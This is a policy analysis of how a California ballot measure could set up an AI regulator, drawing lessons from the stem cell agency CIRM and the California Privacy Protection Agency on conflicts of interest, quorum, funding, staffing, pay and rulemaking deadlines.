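Under the Political Reform Act, income from a source generally stops counting as an interest after 12 months. A former employee of an AI developer who has sold all their shares could then vote on a case against the company, perhaps involving a system they built. CIRM has a stricter rule for its reviewers, who cannot judge an application from anyone with whom they have published in the past year or have a known scientific dispute. An AI measure could bar members for two years from individual cases involving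 a former employer, while letting them vote on general rules, where their knowledge is most valuable.

Money for research is harder to trace. The Political Reform Act focuses on a member's own finances, but a company's grant to a university or charity may never reach the member personally. Duron's case was a conflict under CIRM's procedures because money passed through her nonprofit. An AI regulator's likely candidates include professors whose laboratories accept money or free computing from developers, and staff of nonprofits that depend on donors who made their fortunes in AI. Barring everyone who works at a university that accepts such money would exclude too many people. A narrower rule could cover current funding for the member's own research group, or for the member's employer if it is a small nonprofit, and require members to publicly disclose such funding from the past three years.

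The Institute of Medicine's proposal on nonfinancial conflicts is harder to apply to AI. A patient advocate may favor one disease over another, but members of an AI regulator should bring views on how dangerous AI is. If opponents could disqualify anyone who had called for stricter or looser rules, the board would have few experts. A better rule would cover only members who are paid by a group that lobbies the agency, whichever side it is on, or who have close relatives working for a developer.

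The measure should apply the same disclosure rules to outside experts. CIRM's directors resisted publishing reviewers' interests because they feared losing reviewers. That worry is reasonable for an agency that needs hundreds of volunteers, but an AI regulator would probably pay a few specialists to test models, and their findings could decide whether a product reaches the market.

### Recusal and quorum

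A board can act only with a quorum, the minimum number of members who must attend. CIRM requires 65 percent. Consumer Watchdog's *Stem cell board barely musters quorum* described a meeting that 18 of 27 sitting members attended, exactly the number required, and only until 3 p.m. The board later allowed some members to take part by telephone. California Stem Cell Report pointed out that lowering the requirement to 50 percent would take a change in the law.

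Smaller boards lose their quorum after fewer recusals. The table is based on the assumption that a quorum is a majority of all seats, recused members do not count toward it, and all other members attend.

| Seats | Quorum | Recusals possible with every seat filled | With one vacancy | With two vacancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A five-member board with two empty seats could not decide a case if one member had to recuse because they had once worked for the company. Under a 65 percent rule, even a full board could lose only one member and still act. An official who wanted to stall the agency could leave seats empty so that recusals would block its decisions.

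The state's Political Reform Act lets an official with a conflict of interest take part in a decision that cannot legally be made without them. This exception does not cover breaking a tie, according to the 2010 text published by Justia. But a ballot measure should not depend on conflicted members returning to decide the most sensitive cases.

Alternates would be better. Proposition 14 lets certain CIRM members send a colleague in their place, but the colleague comes from the same institution and so has the same conflict. An AI measure could instead have each appointing official name a standby member at the start, who would follow the same rules and sit whenever that official's appointee was recused or the seat was empty. It could also set the quorum at a majority of the members eligible to vote, with a minimum of three. Without a minimum, a very small group could make major decisions, much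 as seven people decided CIRM's $40 million genomics award.

### Jobs after service

Proposition 24's one-year employment ban covers only businesses that have faced enforcement, a flaw that would matter more in AI. A new AI regulator will have brought few cases, so almost every developer could hire the regulator's members the day after they left. The rule also gives members a reason to oppose enforcement against a company they hope to work for, because enforcement would trigger the ban.

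A ban that covers every developer subject to the agency's rules avoids both problems. It should apply to consulting, board seats and payment in shares as well as ordinary jobs, since StemCells gave Trounson a board seat and stock options. It should also cover the executive director and senior staff, whom Proposition 24's restrictions on members do not reach. Two years would be reasonable for the most senior people. For a junior engineer, a one-year ban on handling matters that involve both the new employer and the agency may be enough, because a longer ban on taking the job at all would drive away people the agency badly needs.

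CIRM's 2014 policy on job discussions is worth putting in the law, with "must" in place of "should." Members and staff would have to report the first contact about a job, whoever made it, and stay out of matters involving that company from then on. If CIRM's president had been under this duty, the agency would have known about his contact with StemCells before he left.

### Where to put the rules and who enforces them

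CIRM's exemptions are in statutes that take a 70 percent vote to amend, while some of its safeguards are in bylaws that the board can change at an ordinary meeting. An AI measure should make its safeguards harder to change than its exemptions. The bans on owning shares and on later employment belong in the initiative's text, and the agency should be able to make them stricter by regulation but not weaker. Dollar limits and disclosure forms can stay adjustable.

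The FPPC is a sensible enforcer because it is independent of the agency and already knows the law. Since 2014 it has also advised officials on section 1090, issuing more than 400 letters. But it took about two years to warn Reed, and told Trounson of its conclusion about seven months after he joined StemCells. The measure could give the FPPC access to the agency's records and emails in such cases, money for the extra work, and a deadline for publishing its findings.

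## Paying for the agency and hiring its staff

CIRM runs on borrowed money. The CPPA receives a guaranteed sum each year from the general fund, the state's main account, and also collects fees from data brokers. Each kind of funding protects an agency from some opponents but exposes it to others. Both agencies took longer to get started than their sponsors had planned.

### Borrowed money

A bond measure can give an agency ten years of money in a single vote, and legislators cannot cut that money when the state budget is tight. But the agency gets none of it until the state sells the bonds, and investors avoid bonds that a court might cancel.

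After the 2004 election, taxpayer groups and the California Family Bioethics Council, which opposed embryo research, sued to overturn Proposition 71. They argued that CIRM's board spent public money without enough state control and that its members had conflicts of interest. A trial judge ruled for CIRM in April 2006, an appeals court agreed in February 2007, and the state supreme court declined to hear the case that May. The lawsuits kept the state from selling ordinary bonds for two and a half years.

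CIRM relied on loans, starting with $3 million from the general fund that Proposition 71 had provided for start-up costs. Philanthropists then bought $45 million in notes, which the state would repay only if it could sell the bonds. The notes paid for CIRM's first grants, made in the spring of 2006 to train young scientists. In July 2006, a day after President Bush vetoed a bill to expand federal funding for embryonic research, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger approved a further loan of $150 million from the general fund.

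An AI regulator would probably face lawsuits too, and from richer opponents. Donors who worry about AI might lend it money, but developers would then complain that one side of the debate was funding their regulator.

Bond money also runs out. SB 1064, the 2010 law that changed several of CIRM's rules, required the agency to write a plan by January 31, 2012, for the end of its bond funding, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Senate Bill 1064* (2013). Some supporters had hoped that income from successful treatments would keep CIRM going, but Ostrov's *Research Topics to Expand as Calif. Passes Stem Cell Measure* reports that this income came to only a few hundred thousand dollars by the 2020 election. CIRM therefore needed voters to approve more bonds.

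Under Proposition 14, the state must take at least ten years to sell the bonds and can take up to 40 years to repay them, with no payments from the general fund for the first five, according to the full text on CIRM's website. Borrowing for that long can make sense for medical research, because patients may benefit for decades, but it makes little sense for a regulator's salaries, since taxpayers in 2068 could still be paying for inspections from 2030.

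### A guaranteed yearly sum

California had a small privacy office before the CPPA, and the loss of its funding explains why Proposition 24 guaranteed the new agency's money. Legislators created the Office of Privacy Protection in 2000. *A Closer Look at the CPRA's Privacy Protection Agency* (Kemp, 2020) reports that the office shrank from $1.1 million and nine staff in 2001 to $500,000 and seven positions in 2011. Governor Jerry Brown cut it from the budget in 2012. Kemp, who would later run the CPPA, argued during the Proposition 24 campaign that legislators would not be able to cut the new agency's funding in the same way.

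*Civil Code section 1798.199.95*, as published by Public.Law, guarantees the CPPA $5 million for the 2020–21 fiscal year, which was half over when the agency began, and $10 million for every later year, "adjusted for cost-of-living changes." Legislators must also provide any additional funding that is "necessary," a word the section does not define.

The California Privacy Protection Agency had to request its inflation adjustment, and for the first years nobody did. In 2023 the board told staff to request it, and the agency received a permanent increase of $1.215 million and a one-time payment of $602,000 for the missed years, according to its *Budget Update and Planning* (2023). Staff then planned to ask legislators to make future adjustments automatic.

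Guaranteed funding also doesn't give an agency permission to hire. The governor's Department of Finance decides which requests for new positions go into the governor's budget. *Board and Agency Policies and Practices* (Laird, 2022) sets out the calendar for the CPPA's board. The agency submits its requests in early September and answers the department's questions during the fall. It may not learn the result until the governor publishes a budget on January 10. Legislators vote by June 15, and the fiscal year begins on July 1. An agency that needs another investigator in September therefore waits about ten months before it can fill the job.

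For 2023–24 the CPPA asked for seven positions in enforcement and information technology but no extra money, because it could already pay for them. A governor who wanted to weaken an AI regulator could refuse it staff without cutting its guaranteed money. An AI measure should let the agency create positions within its guaranteed budget without the department's approval. It should also name the inflation index and the date on which the state controller applies it.

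Proposition 24's opponents disagreed about whether the agency's funding was too small or too large. Media Alliance, an advocacy group, called it "paltry," while a coalition that included the Consumer Federation of California objected to spending more than $100 million over a decade. AdExchanger's *Does the California Privacy Protection Agency Have Enough Resources* compared the $10 million with the more than $13 million that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent on lobbying in Washington in one year. That comparison reflects the companies' wealth rather than a regulator's needs. In its first years the CPPA could not hire people fast enough to spend the money it had.

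### Fees from the industry

Data brokers pay for the registry and the deletion website, called DROP, that the Delete Act assigned to the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA). The agency raised brokers' annual fee from $400 to $6,600 to cover the cost of DROP. Its *Data Broker Deletion Request Opt-Out Platform* (2025) put that cost at about $7.6 million.

Fee revenue holds up well in a budget crisis because legislators save taxpayers nothing by cutting fees. It can also grow with the agency's work, but it depends on how many companies register. The number of registered brokers rose from 206 in 2019–20 to 576 in 2022–23, then fell to 540. The agency predicted 1,160 for 2026–27. That year's budget draws $5.7 million from broker fees, which would require about 870 brokers paying $6,600 each. If only 600 registered, the fees would raise about $4 million, and the agency would have to use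 savings, charge more or spend less.

An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to charge. If five developers shared a $20 million budget equally, each would pay $4 million, less than 1 percent of revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold in New York's RAISE Act. But the agency would lose a fifth of its income if one of them left the state, merged with another or refused to pay while it fought the fee in court. Officials might hesitate to take action that could drive a large payer away.

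A fee must also stay close to the cost of regulation. California's constitution treats a charge well above that cost as a tax, and an agency cannot impose a tax by regulation. The AI Safety Commission measure included its own fee schedule.

### Fines

Fines are the least dependable source of money. Under Proposition 24 they go into the Consumer Privacy Fund, which exists mainly to offset enforcement costs, but the agencies can spend the money only after legislators appropriate it. By April 2025 legislators had not yet done so, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2025).

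The original rules also required the state to permanently invest 91 percent of the money left at the end of each year, with the earnings going to the general fund, and to set aside 9 percent for grants. Investigations can last longer than a budget year, so the CPPA could lose the proceeds of one case before it needed them for the next. The governor's administration proposed separate accounts for the CPPA and the Department of Justice, with each keeping 95 percent of the money from its own cases. A 2024 bill (LegiScan, *CA AB3286*) had already allowed legislators to use the fund for the CPPA's other costs.

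Letting an agency keep its fines gives it a reason to choose cases that bring large fines. A company could also argue that the officials judging its case benefit from finding a violation. The sums at the CPPA are still small. The fund supplies $1.3 million of its 2026–27 budget, mostly for enforcement staff. An AI measure could reduce this incentive by sending fines to the general fund, or to AI safety research that another body administers.

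### The CPPA's first year

The five board members of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) first met on June 14, 2021, when the agency had no employees. The agency's *Meeting Minutes* (2021) list four staff, all on loan. An analyst from the state's homelessness council called the roll, and the chief counsel of a cannabis appeals panel also helped. Laird, then a lawyer at the state's consumer services agency, told members they would have to submit their regulations by about mid-May 2022 to meet Proposition 24's July deadline.

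Proposition 24's supporters had expected a faster start. The measure required the attorney general to lend staff until the agency had its own, so Kemp wrote in 2020 that the agency could "hit the ground running." He also expected most of the attorney general's new privacy staff to move to the agency. At the board's first meeting, a member asked about borrowing the people who had written the earlier regulations. An official replied that the CPPA could not employ a deputy attorney general because that job classification exists only in the Department of Justice. The board could only explore other ways to get help.

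Without staff, the board put off taking over rulemaking from the attorney general, according to McGuireWoods (2021), a law firm. It turned first to hiring an executive director. Urban (2021), in *Chairperson's Update*, recorded the steps:

| Date in 2021 | Step |
|---|---|
| June 14 | Board approves the job |
| June 16 | Agency asks the state's human resources department to approve the pay |
| July 7 | Human resources department approves the pay |
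| July 14 | Agency asks the Department of Finance for approval |
| July 20–26 | Department of Finance approves, faster than usual |
| July 28 | Agency posts the job |
| August 29 | Applications close |

It took 44 days just to advertise the director's job, even though the chair pressed the human resources department every week. Hiring for most other jobs would involve more rules, because only the director and one other post were outside the civil service. Meanwhile, the Department of General Services lent the agency a half-time interim head of administration.

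The board chose Ashkan Soltani, a technologist, who started in October 2021. By the following February he had two analysts, a law clerk and some help from the Department of Justice. He described the work as "building the car while driving it," according to Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Announces Rulemaking Details* (2022). National Law Review's *California Delays Publication Of CPRA Final Regulations* (2022) reported that the agency said that month it would miss the July deadline for its regulations because of delays in hiring staff and starting operations.

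CIRM's law handled appointments better by letting the board begin work once officials had filled 60 percent of its seats, so one slow appointment could not delay the start.

An AI measure could save several months by naming an interim director, such as a senior official in the Department of Technology, and by letting the board set the first director's pay itself. It should name the offices that must lend staff, say how many and for how long, and override any job classification that would prevent the loans. The agency should also be able to hire without civil service examinations for its first two years, since the people it needs most will have other job offers.

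### Staff and budgets since 2021

Board papers from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) show how it grew. Chitambira, the agency's head of administration, counts its staff by quarter in *Annual Hiring Update* (2024) and *Administrative & Budget Update* (2025). *Administrative & Budget Update* (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025) gives the agency's positions and budget up to 2025–26, and *Administrative & Budget Update* (Chitambira, 2026) gives the latest figures.

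| Fiscal year (July to June) | Authorized positions | Staff at end of year | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | – | 0 | $5.0 million |
| 2021–22 | – | 8 | $10.0 million |
| 2022–23 | 34 | 26 | $10.9 million |
| 2023–24 | 48 | 40 | $12.6 million, plus $6 million carried over |
| 2024–25 | 52 | 47 | $14.2 million |
| 2025–26 | 53 | – | $16.6 million |
| 2026–27 | Nine new positions | – | $19.7 million |

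Most of these figures are budgets, which can differ from what the agency spent. The CPPA labeled the $14.2 million for 2024–25 as spending, but it had published the same total in March 2025, almost four months before the fiscal year ended.

Early on, the California Privacy Protection Agency had money but not enough people. In 2022–23 it planned to spend 62 percent of its budget on salaries and benefits, but these made up only 29 percent of the spending it reported, according to its *Budget Update and Planning* (2024). The budget had originally set aside only 7 percent for advertising privacy rights, which is part of the agency's job, but the agency kept $6 million for media and outreach the next year.

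The enforcement division was furthest behind in hiring. Only 10 percent of its permanent positions were filled when the agency's power to enforce the law took effect on July 1, 2023, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Hiring Update and Diversity Metrics* (2023). A year later, 82 percent were filled. By April 2025 the agency had hired all its enforcement attorneys but had not added technologists at the same rate, and it told legislators that it needed technical help to build cases.

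Audits have taken even longer. Proposition 24 created the post of chief privacy auditor. In 2024 Soltani said the agency would soon advertise the job, according to IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals. Two years later, the agency's list for its next budget still included "develop the audit team."

General fund money has risen only 6 percent in the two years since 2024–25, while the total budget has risen 39 percent. Broker fees and fines supplied most of the total increase. *Administrative & Budget Update* (Chitambira 2026) shows that in February the governor had proposed a total of $17.5 million for 2026–27. The final budget was $2.2 million higher, and all of the extra money came from the data broker fund.

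Money from brokers pays for work on brokers, so the CPPA can expand that program more easily than its work on the rest of the economy. An AI regulator that funded its inspections from fees and everything else from a fixed yearly sum could likewise have plenty of money to examine registered developers and little to find companies that should have registered.

The agency also outgrew its offices. In early 2025 it was subleasing 1,036 square feet in Sacramento, although many employees worked elsewhere. State property experts thought it needed about 7,100 square feet. Contracts were slow because another department handled them, so in 2026 the CPPA began building its own purchasing team. An AI regulator that rents computing power and hires outside testers would need such a team in its first year.

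### CIRM's staff cap

Proposition 71 allowed CIRM 50 employees, not counting members of the working groups that advised it. The measure's sponsors presumably wanted to reassure voters with this limit that the money would go to research. The measure already limited administrative spending to 6 percent of the bond money, with 3 percent for running research grants and 3 percent for general administration.

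The two limits kept CIRM's staff very small. The Institute of Medicine noted that the board and its working groups did jobs, such as selecting grants, that staff do at most research organizations.

By 2010 CIRM's president, Alan Trounson, was warning that the quality of its work could suffer without more staff, according to California Stem Cell Report's *Compromise on Legislation Removing CIRM Staff Cap* (2010). Legislators removed the agency's staff cap that year in SB 1064.

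CIRM had said it might hire up to 15 more people, after which it would run out of office space. California Stem Cell Report (2010) pointed out that each extra salary would also use up CIRM's administrative money sooner. By 2012 the agency had 53 employees, only three more than the old limit of 50.

The sponsors of Proposition 14 still capped the staff at 70 full-time employees, plus 15 to work on patients' access to treatments. They also raised the administrative share to 7.5 percent of the new bond money. Voters may well like a promise to limit staff, but changing the cap will again require a 70 percent vote in each house.

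A fixed limit would do more damage at an AI regulator than at CIRM, which could predict its workload because it decided how many grants to offer. A regulator's workload depends on how many developers there are, how often they release models and how many serious incidents occur, and those numbers can double within a year. Sponsors who want to promise a lean agency could instead require it to publish its staff numbers and administrative costs every year, so that voters and legislators can judge them.

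### Changes of executive director

Soltani's departure became public in November 2024, the month the board sent its automated decision rules out for formal public comment. He left in January 2025, and Kemp took over that April. On November 24, 2026, Kemp announced that he was leaving for a job that begins in January, according to Smalley. The CPPA will soon have its third permanent director in little more than five years.

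The agency's first change in leadership came while business groups and legislators were pressing it to narrow its rules. Between late 2024 and the spring of 2025 it lost its director and Vinhcent Le, the board member who had led work on the rules. The staff still finished them that summer. The departures may have made the agency more cautious, but there is no way to separate their effect from that of the pressure.

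Kemp leaves at a calmer time, after the launch of DROP, but the agency was also looking for a new deputy director of administration, who oversees budgets and hiring. It had to advertise that job a second time, with applications due by October 1, 2026 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Deputy Director of Administration, Career Executive Assignment Level B*, 2026).

SB 1064 required CIRM to write a succession plan for its leaders, and an AI measure should require the same of its agency. When the director leaves, the measure should automatically make the chief deputy acting director with full powers and require the board to start its search within 30 days. A fixed term of four or five years for the director might also help, provided the board could still dismiss one who performed poorly.

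### Paying AI specialists

State salaries make it hard to hire people who understand advanced AI. The California Department of Finance (2024) lists the monthly pay of an Information Technology Specialist III, the grade the CPPA uses for its technical investigators. The California Department of Finance's *Business Consumer Services and Housing* (2024) gives the pay range for an experienced state lawyer. The table converts these figures and the pay of the CPPA's head of administration to annual amounts.

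| Job | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| Information Technology Specialist III (2024) | $102,000–$137,000 |
| Attorney III (2024–25) | $123,000–$158,000 |
| CPPA deputy director of administration (2026) | $146,000–$173,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff (2025) | About $85,000–$190,000 |

According to the advertisement for the CPPA post, people new to state government start at the minimum pay for their grade, so an engineer with fifteen years at an AI company would join as an Information Technology Specialist III on about $102,000. Leading AI companies often pay such engineers several times as much and also give them shares, which they would have to give up under the conflict-of-interest rules an AI regulator needs.

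The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, pays technical staff more than the ordinary civil service scale by adding an allowance for technical skill. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, including the allowance, which at the top level was larger than the civil service salary. The institute had more than 100 technical staff that year and a budget of about £66 million, more than four times the CPPA's. Because it cannot fine or license anyone, it may also appeal more to researchers who want to study models but not police companies.

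Other governments have had more trouble. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, soon after the change of president. That June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff is much smaller than the British institute's. The EU AI Office, which enforces Europe's rules on general-purpose AI models, had more than 125 staff in 2025, but these included lawyers and policy officials. It hired many of its technical specialists on the European Commission's fixed pay scales for contract staff.

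California has its own precedent for higher pay. Proposition 71 required CIRM's board to set salaries within the range that the state's medical schools and nonprofit research institutes pay, which let the agency compete for scientists. Trounson earned about $490,000 a year. His pay drew criticism, as a regulator's would, but the board could point to university salaries as a public standard.

An AI measure could tie pay for technical jobs to what the University of California and the national laboratories pay computer scientists, and let the board add an allowance for scarce skills. Lawyers and administrators could stay on ordinary state pay scales, since the CPPA eventually filled its attorney jobs. The board should make the allowance public and review it every two years.

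A drafter can estimate staffing costs from the CPPA's figures. Salaries and benefits for its 49 general fund positions came to $10 million in 2025–26, or about $205,000 each. In its request for DROP staff, benefits added about 60 percent to pay. At that rate, an engineer earning $190,000, the top of the British range, would cost about $300,000 a year. Fifty engineers would cost about $15 million, which is more than the CPPA gets from the general fund and doesn't include lawyers, offices or computing time.

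## Writing the first rules on time

Proposition 24 required the CPPA to adopt final rules on 15 subjects by July 1, 2022, but the agency's first director started work in October 2021, about nine months before the deadline. The agency finished the rules on 12 subjects nine months late and those on the other three more than three years late. An AI regulator would normally follow the same state procedure, so a drafter should know how long each step takes before choosing a deadline.

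### How California makes a regulation

California's Administrative Procedure Act governs most state rulemaking. It is meant to give the public a say and keep rules clear, necessary and legally valid, according to the state Office of Administrative Law's *What is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA)?* An agency may not avoid the procedure by issuing informal guidance and enforcing it as law, a practice known as "underground regulation."

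The table gives the shortest time for each step. Most of the figures come from the California Office of Administrative Law's *Why do agencies adopt regulations?* The ten days for the notice come from the California Office of Administrative Law's (2021) rules for its own filings.

| Step | What happens | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary comment | The agency gathers information and may show the public early drafts | None |
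| Economic assessment | For costly rules, the agency sends the Department of Finance an estimate of their effects | 60 days |
| Notice | The agency submits its proposal for publication in a weekly state register | 10 days |
| Public comment | Anyone can comment in writing or ask for a hearing | 45 days |
| Comment on changes | The public comments on substantial revisions | 15 days |
| Legal review | The Office of Administrative Law approves or rejects the rules | 30 working days (about 42 days) |
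| Effective date | The rules take effect on the next quarterly date | 31 days |

These times add up to 203 days, nearly seven months, for a costly rule that the agency revises once. The total does not include time to draft the rule or read comments, and the agency must answer every relevant comment that arrives on time. A cheaper rule that the agency does not revise could take effect in about 128 days.

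Few important rules on advanced AI would fall below California's threshold for a full economic assessment. The California Department of General Services' *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment for Major Regulations* (2014) requires one for any rule with an impact above $50 million in a 12-month period, and the agency may not subtract benefits from costs when calculating that impact. Five developers that each spent just over $10 million on compliance in that period would exceed the threshold. The assessment must cover jobs, investment and innovation, and compare the proposal with alternatives. If the agency did not list the rule with the Department of Finance by February 1 that year, the 60-day period becomes 90 days.

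Once the agency publishes its notice, it has one year to send the finished rules for legal review. It can make substantial changes after a 15-day comment period if people could have foreseen them from the original notice. Otherwise it must publish a new notice and take comments for another 45 days. An agency can therefore narrow a proposal fairly easily, but widening it may mean starting again.

Waiting for a rule to take effect can add several months. A rule that the Office of Administrative Law files on August 31 takes effect on October 1, but one it files the next day does not take effect until January 1. An agency can ask for an earlier date if it has good cause.

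### The CPPA's two packages

The agency split its 15 subjects into two packages. The first covered 12, including consumers' new right to correct personal data. The dates below come mainly from the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations (March 2023)* and *California's Office of Administrative Law Approves CCPA Regulations* (2023).

| Date | First package |
|---|---|
| November 3, 2020 | Voters pass Proposition 24 |
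| Fall 2021 | Agency asks for preliminary comments |
| March 29–30, 2022 | Agency holds public information sessions |
| May 4–6, 2022 | Interested groups speak at three days of sessions |
| July 1, 2022 | Legal deadline for final rules |
| July 8, 2022 | Agency publishes formal notice and takes comments until August 25 |
| November 3–21, 2022 | Public comments on changes |
| February 3, 2023 | Board adopts the rules unanimously |
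| February 14, 2023 | Agency submits them for legal review |
| March 29, 2023 | Office of Administrative Law approves them, and they take effect |

The rules took effect 271 days after the deadline and 876 days after the vote. The agency published its formal notice a week after it was supposed to have finished the rules, and the formal process then took 264 days. At that pace, the agency would have had to publish the notice by October 10, 2021, to meet the deadline. Its director arrived that same month.

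The second package covered automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits, revised older rules, and explained when insurance companies must follow the privacy law. CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology, and Insurance Regulations* lists most of the dates, and CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) gives the compliance deadlines for businesses.

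| Date | Second package |
|---|---|
| February 10 – March 27, 2023 | Agency takes preliminary comments |
| August 28, 2023 | Agency releases early materials |
| May 2024 | Agency holds three public sessions on drafts |
| August 2024 | Economists complete the economic assessment |
| September 20, 2024 | Department of Finance comments on the assessment |
| November 22, 2024 | Agency publishes formal notice and takes comments until February 19, 2025 |
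| May 9 – June 2, 2025 | Public comments on changes |
| July 24, 2025 | Board adopts the rules |
| August 8, 2025 | Agency submits them for legal review |
| September 22, 2025 | Office of Administrative Law approves them |
| January 1, 2026 | Rules take effect, and businesses begin risk assessments |
| January 1, 2027 | Businesses must follow the automated decision rules |
| April 1, 2028 | Businesses submit the first risk assessment summaries, and those with revenue above $100 million certify their audits |
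| April 1, 2029 | Businesses with $50 million to $100 million certify their audits |
| April 1, 2030 | Smaller businesses certify their audits |

The August 2023 date comes from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The last businesses will certify their first audits almost nine and a half years after the vote.

Most of the delay came before the formal process began. The CPPA asked for comments on these three subjects in fall 2021 and again in February 2023, then spent 651 days on preliminary work before publishing its formal notice. The rules took effect 405 days after the notice, partly because the CPPA extended the first formal comment period by five weeks after the Los Angeles wildfires.

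The Office of Administrative Law took its full 30 working days to review each package. It approved the second on September 22, 2025, three weeks too late for an October 1 effective date. A drafter should assume that legal review will take the full period.

### The lawsuit over the missed deadline

Proposition 24 let enforcement begin on July 1, 2023, a year after the deadline for final regulations. The California Chamber of Commerce sued on March 30, 2023, the day after the first package took effect. It argued that voters had meant to give businesses a year to prepare, and asked the court to delay enforcement until a year after the agency had completed rules on all 15 subjects. It also asked the court to order the agency to finish the remaining three promptly.

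On June 30, 2023, one day before enforcement was to start, the Sacramento Superior Court gave the Chamber part of what it wanted. The judge barred the agency from enforcing any new regulation until a year after it became final, which would have delayed enforcement of the first package until March 29, 2024. CalChamber's *Sac Court* (2023) presented the ruling as a matter of fairness, since companies could not comply with rules they had not seen. The judge left the older privacy regulations in force and did not order the agency to finish the missing ones.

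The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision on February 9, 2024, in *California Privacy Protection Agency v. Superior Court*. The three judges agreed that the agency had broken a mandatory duty by missing the 2022 deadline. But a court can order an agency to do something only if the law clearly requires the agency to do it. Proposition 24 set a fixed date for enforcement and did not require the one-year wait after each finished rule that the trial judge had ordered.

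The appeals court then looked for evidence that voters wanted a one-year gap even if the rules were late. The official voter guide did not explain the gap, which might have been meant to help businesses prepare, as the Chamber argued, or to let the new agency hire staff and set up its procedures. The judges also noted that businesses had other protection, because regulations let the agency consider how recently a rule had taken effect when deciding whether to investigate. The court would not impose a delay without "explicit and forceful language" requiring one.

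The agency won its appeal, but by then the trial judge's order had blocked enforcement of the new rules for more than seven months, and only 49 days of the delay remained. The order stayed in force during the appeal because the agency did not ask for it to be suspended. The ruling mattered more for the second package of rules, which would otherwise have faced the same one-year wait.

The appeals court left open whether a judge could order the agency to finish its rules on the last three subjects sooner. It confirmed that people can sue to enforce an agency's deadline, and noted that the Chamber had waited nine months to sue without explaining why. A deadline in an initiative is therefore binding, but missing it does not automatically suspend the rest of the law. Sponsors who want a missed deadline to have some other result must write it into the measure.

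They could have copied a clause from the 2018 privacy act that linked enforcement to the rules but limited how long a delay could last. It barred the attorney general from enforcing the act until six months after final regulations or July 1, 2020, whichever came first. The July date applied because the Office of Administrative Law did not approve the regulations until August 2020.

### Why the rules were late

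A staff shortage best explains the delay to the first package of rules, and the agency blamed slow hiring. The board first met 223 days after the vote, which left 382 days to finish the rules.

But the agency had 40 staff by mid-2024 and still took until November to publish its second proposal. The subject was harder, and board members, businesses and advocates disagreed about how far rules on automated decisions could go. By May 2025 the board had narrowed the draft after pressure from industry and politicians.

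Disputes over the rules also add to the staff's work. The agency received more than 150 letters on its first rules package in about two months, according to Industry Insider's *State Privacy Agency Faces Pressure from Business, Consumer Groups* (2023), and staff had to answer every comment. TechNet, a technology trade group, commented that Proposition 24 did not require companies to honor browser settings that opt people out of data sales, and staff replied that this misread the law. In the second package's last comment period, 70 commenters sent more than 575 pages, the National Law Review (2025) reported, and the agency made no further changes.

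Combining three subjects in one package probably made the delay worse. For example, the board could not adopt rules on cybersecurity audits while it was still arguing about automated decisions. The agency needed only one economic assessment and one formal notice, but it had to estimate the cost of everything together. In July 2024, the benefits section of the CPPA's 117-page *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) was still blank because the Department of Finance had not yet reviewed the *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* by Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024).

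The one-year limit added pressure at the end. Staff warned the board in May 2025 that missing the November cutoff would require a new notice, a new economic assessment and another 45 days of comment, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025). If the Office of Administrative Law rejected the rules, the agency would have 120 days to fix them. Mactaggart still wanted a longer comment period. The board settled on 24 days, nine more than the minimum.

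By comparison, the agency took formal comments on the rules for DROP, its data deletion website, in March 2025 and launched the site on January 1, 2026. The procedure and the year were largely the same as for the second package, but the task was much narrower and the Delete Act had already settled the main policy question. This suggests that scope and disagreement slowed the second package more than the procedure did.

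Open-meeting rules had a smaller effect, and probably delayed the agency by weeks rather than years. Because a majority of the board cannot meet privately and the public must have ten days' notice of a meeting, each round of revisions had to wait for a public session. Comments on the final changes closed on June 2, 2025, and the board voted 52 days later, on July 24, but staff needed some of that time to read the comments.

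The agency now seems to prefer smaller packages. CPPA's *November 5* (2026) lists board papers for one draft proposal and for two other topics still at the preliminary stage. One of these topics is making privacy rights easier to use. *Reducing Friction in the Exercise of Privacy Rights* (Anderson and McCulloh, 2026) reports more than 40 preliminary comments, totaling over 375 pages, on that topic and a related one. Even a narrow subject requires a good deal of reading before the formal process starts.

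### How this compares with the pace of AI

In February 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the agency opened a new round of comments on automated decisions. OpenAI released GPT-4 before that comment period closed, and GPT-5 the day before the agency submitted its finished rules for review.

This mattered less for the CPPA than it would for an AI safety regulator. The CPPA's rules cover decisions about people, such as whether they get a loan or a job, and apply to any software that replaces human judgment. A frontier AI regulator would write rules about the models themselves, and leading developers in 2026 release new models every few weeks or months. A company that released one every two months would release three during the shortest possible rulemaking for a costly rule, and six between the formal notice of the CPPA's second package and the date it took effect.

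Regulations should therefore set duties that will outlast any particular model, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release and reporting the results. The agency could then set detailed conditions in each developer's license. A decision about one company does not require full rulemaking, but the agency could not use licenses to impose a general rule it had never adopted.

### Drafting options

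**Duties in the measure itself.** Proposition 24 kept the older privacy rules in force until the new ones became enforceable, so consumers kept the protection they already had. The three new subjects had no older rules, and the agency said it would not enforce the law on them until it had written some. Most of an AI regulator's work would also have no older rules to fall back on. A measure creating one should therefore include a few basic duties that apply from a fixed date, such as giving the agency test results and reporting serious incidents, and let the agency replace the details later by regulation.

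Proposition 71 instead let CIRM's board adopt interim regulations without the usual procedure, and these lasted 270 days unless permanent ones replaced them sooner. That gave CIRM a quick start, but its rules applied to scientists who sought its funding. AI developers would have more reason than those scientists to challenge rules they had no chance to comment on.

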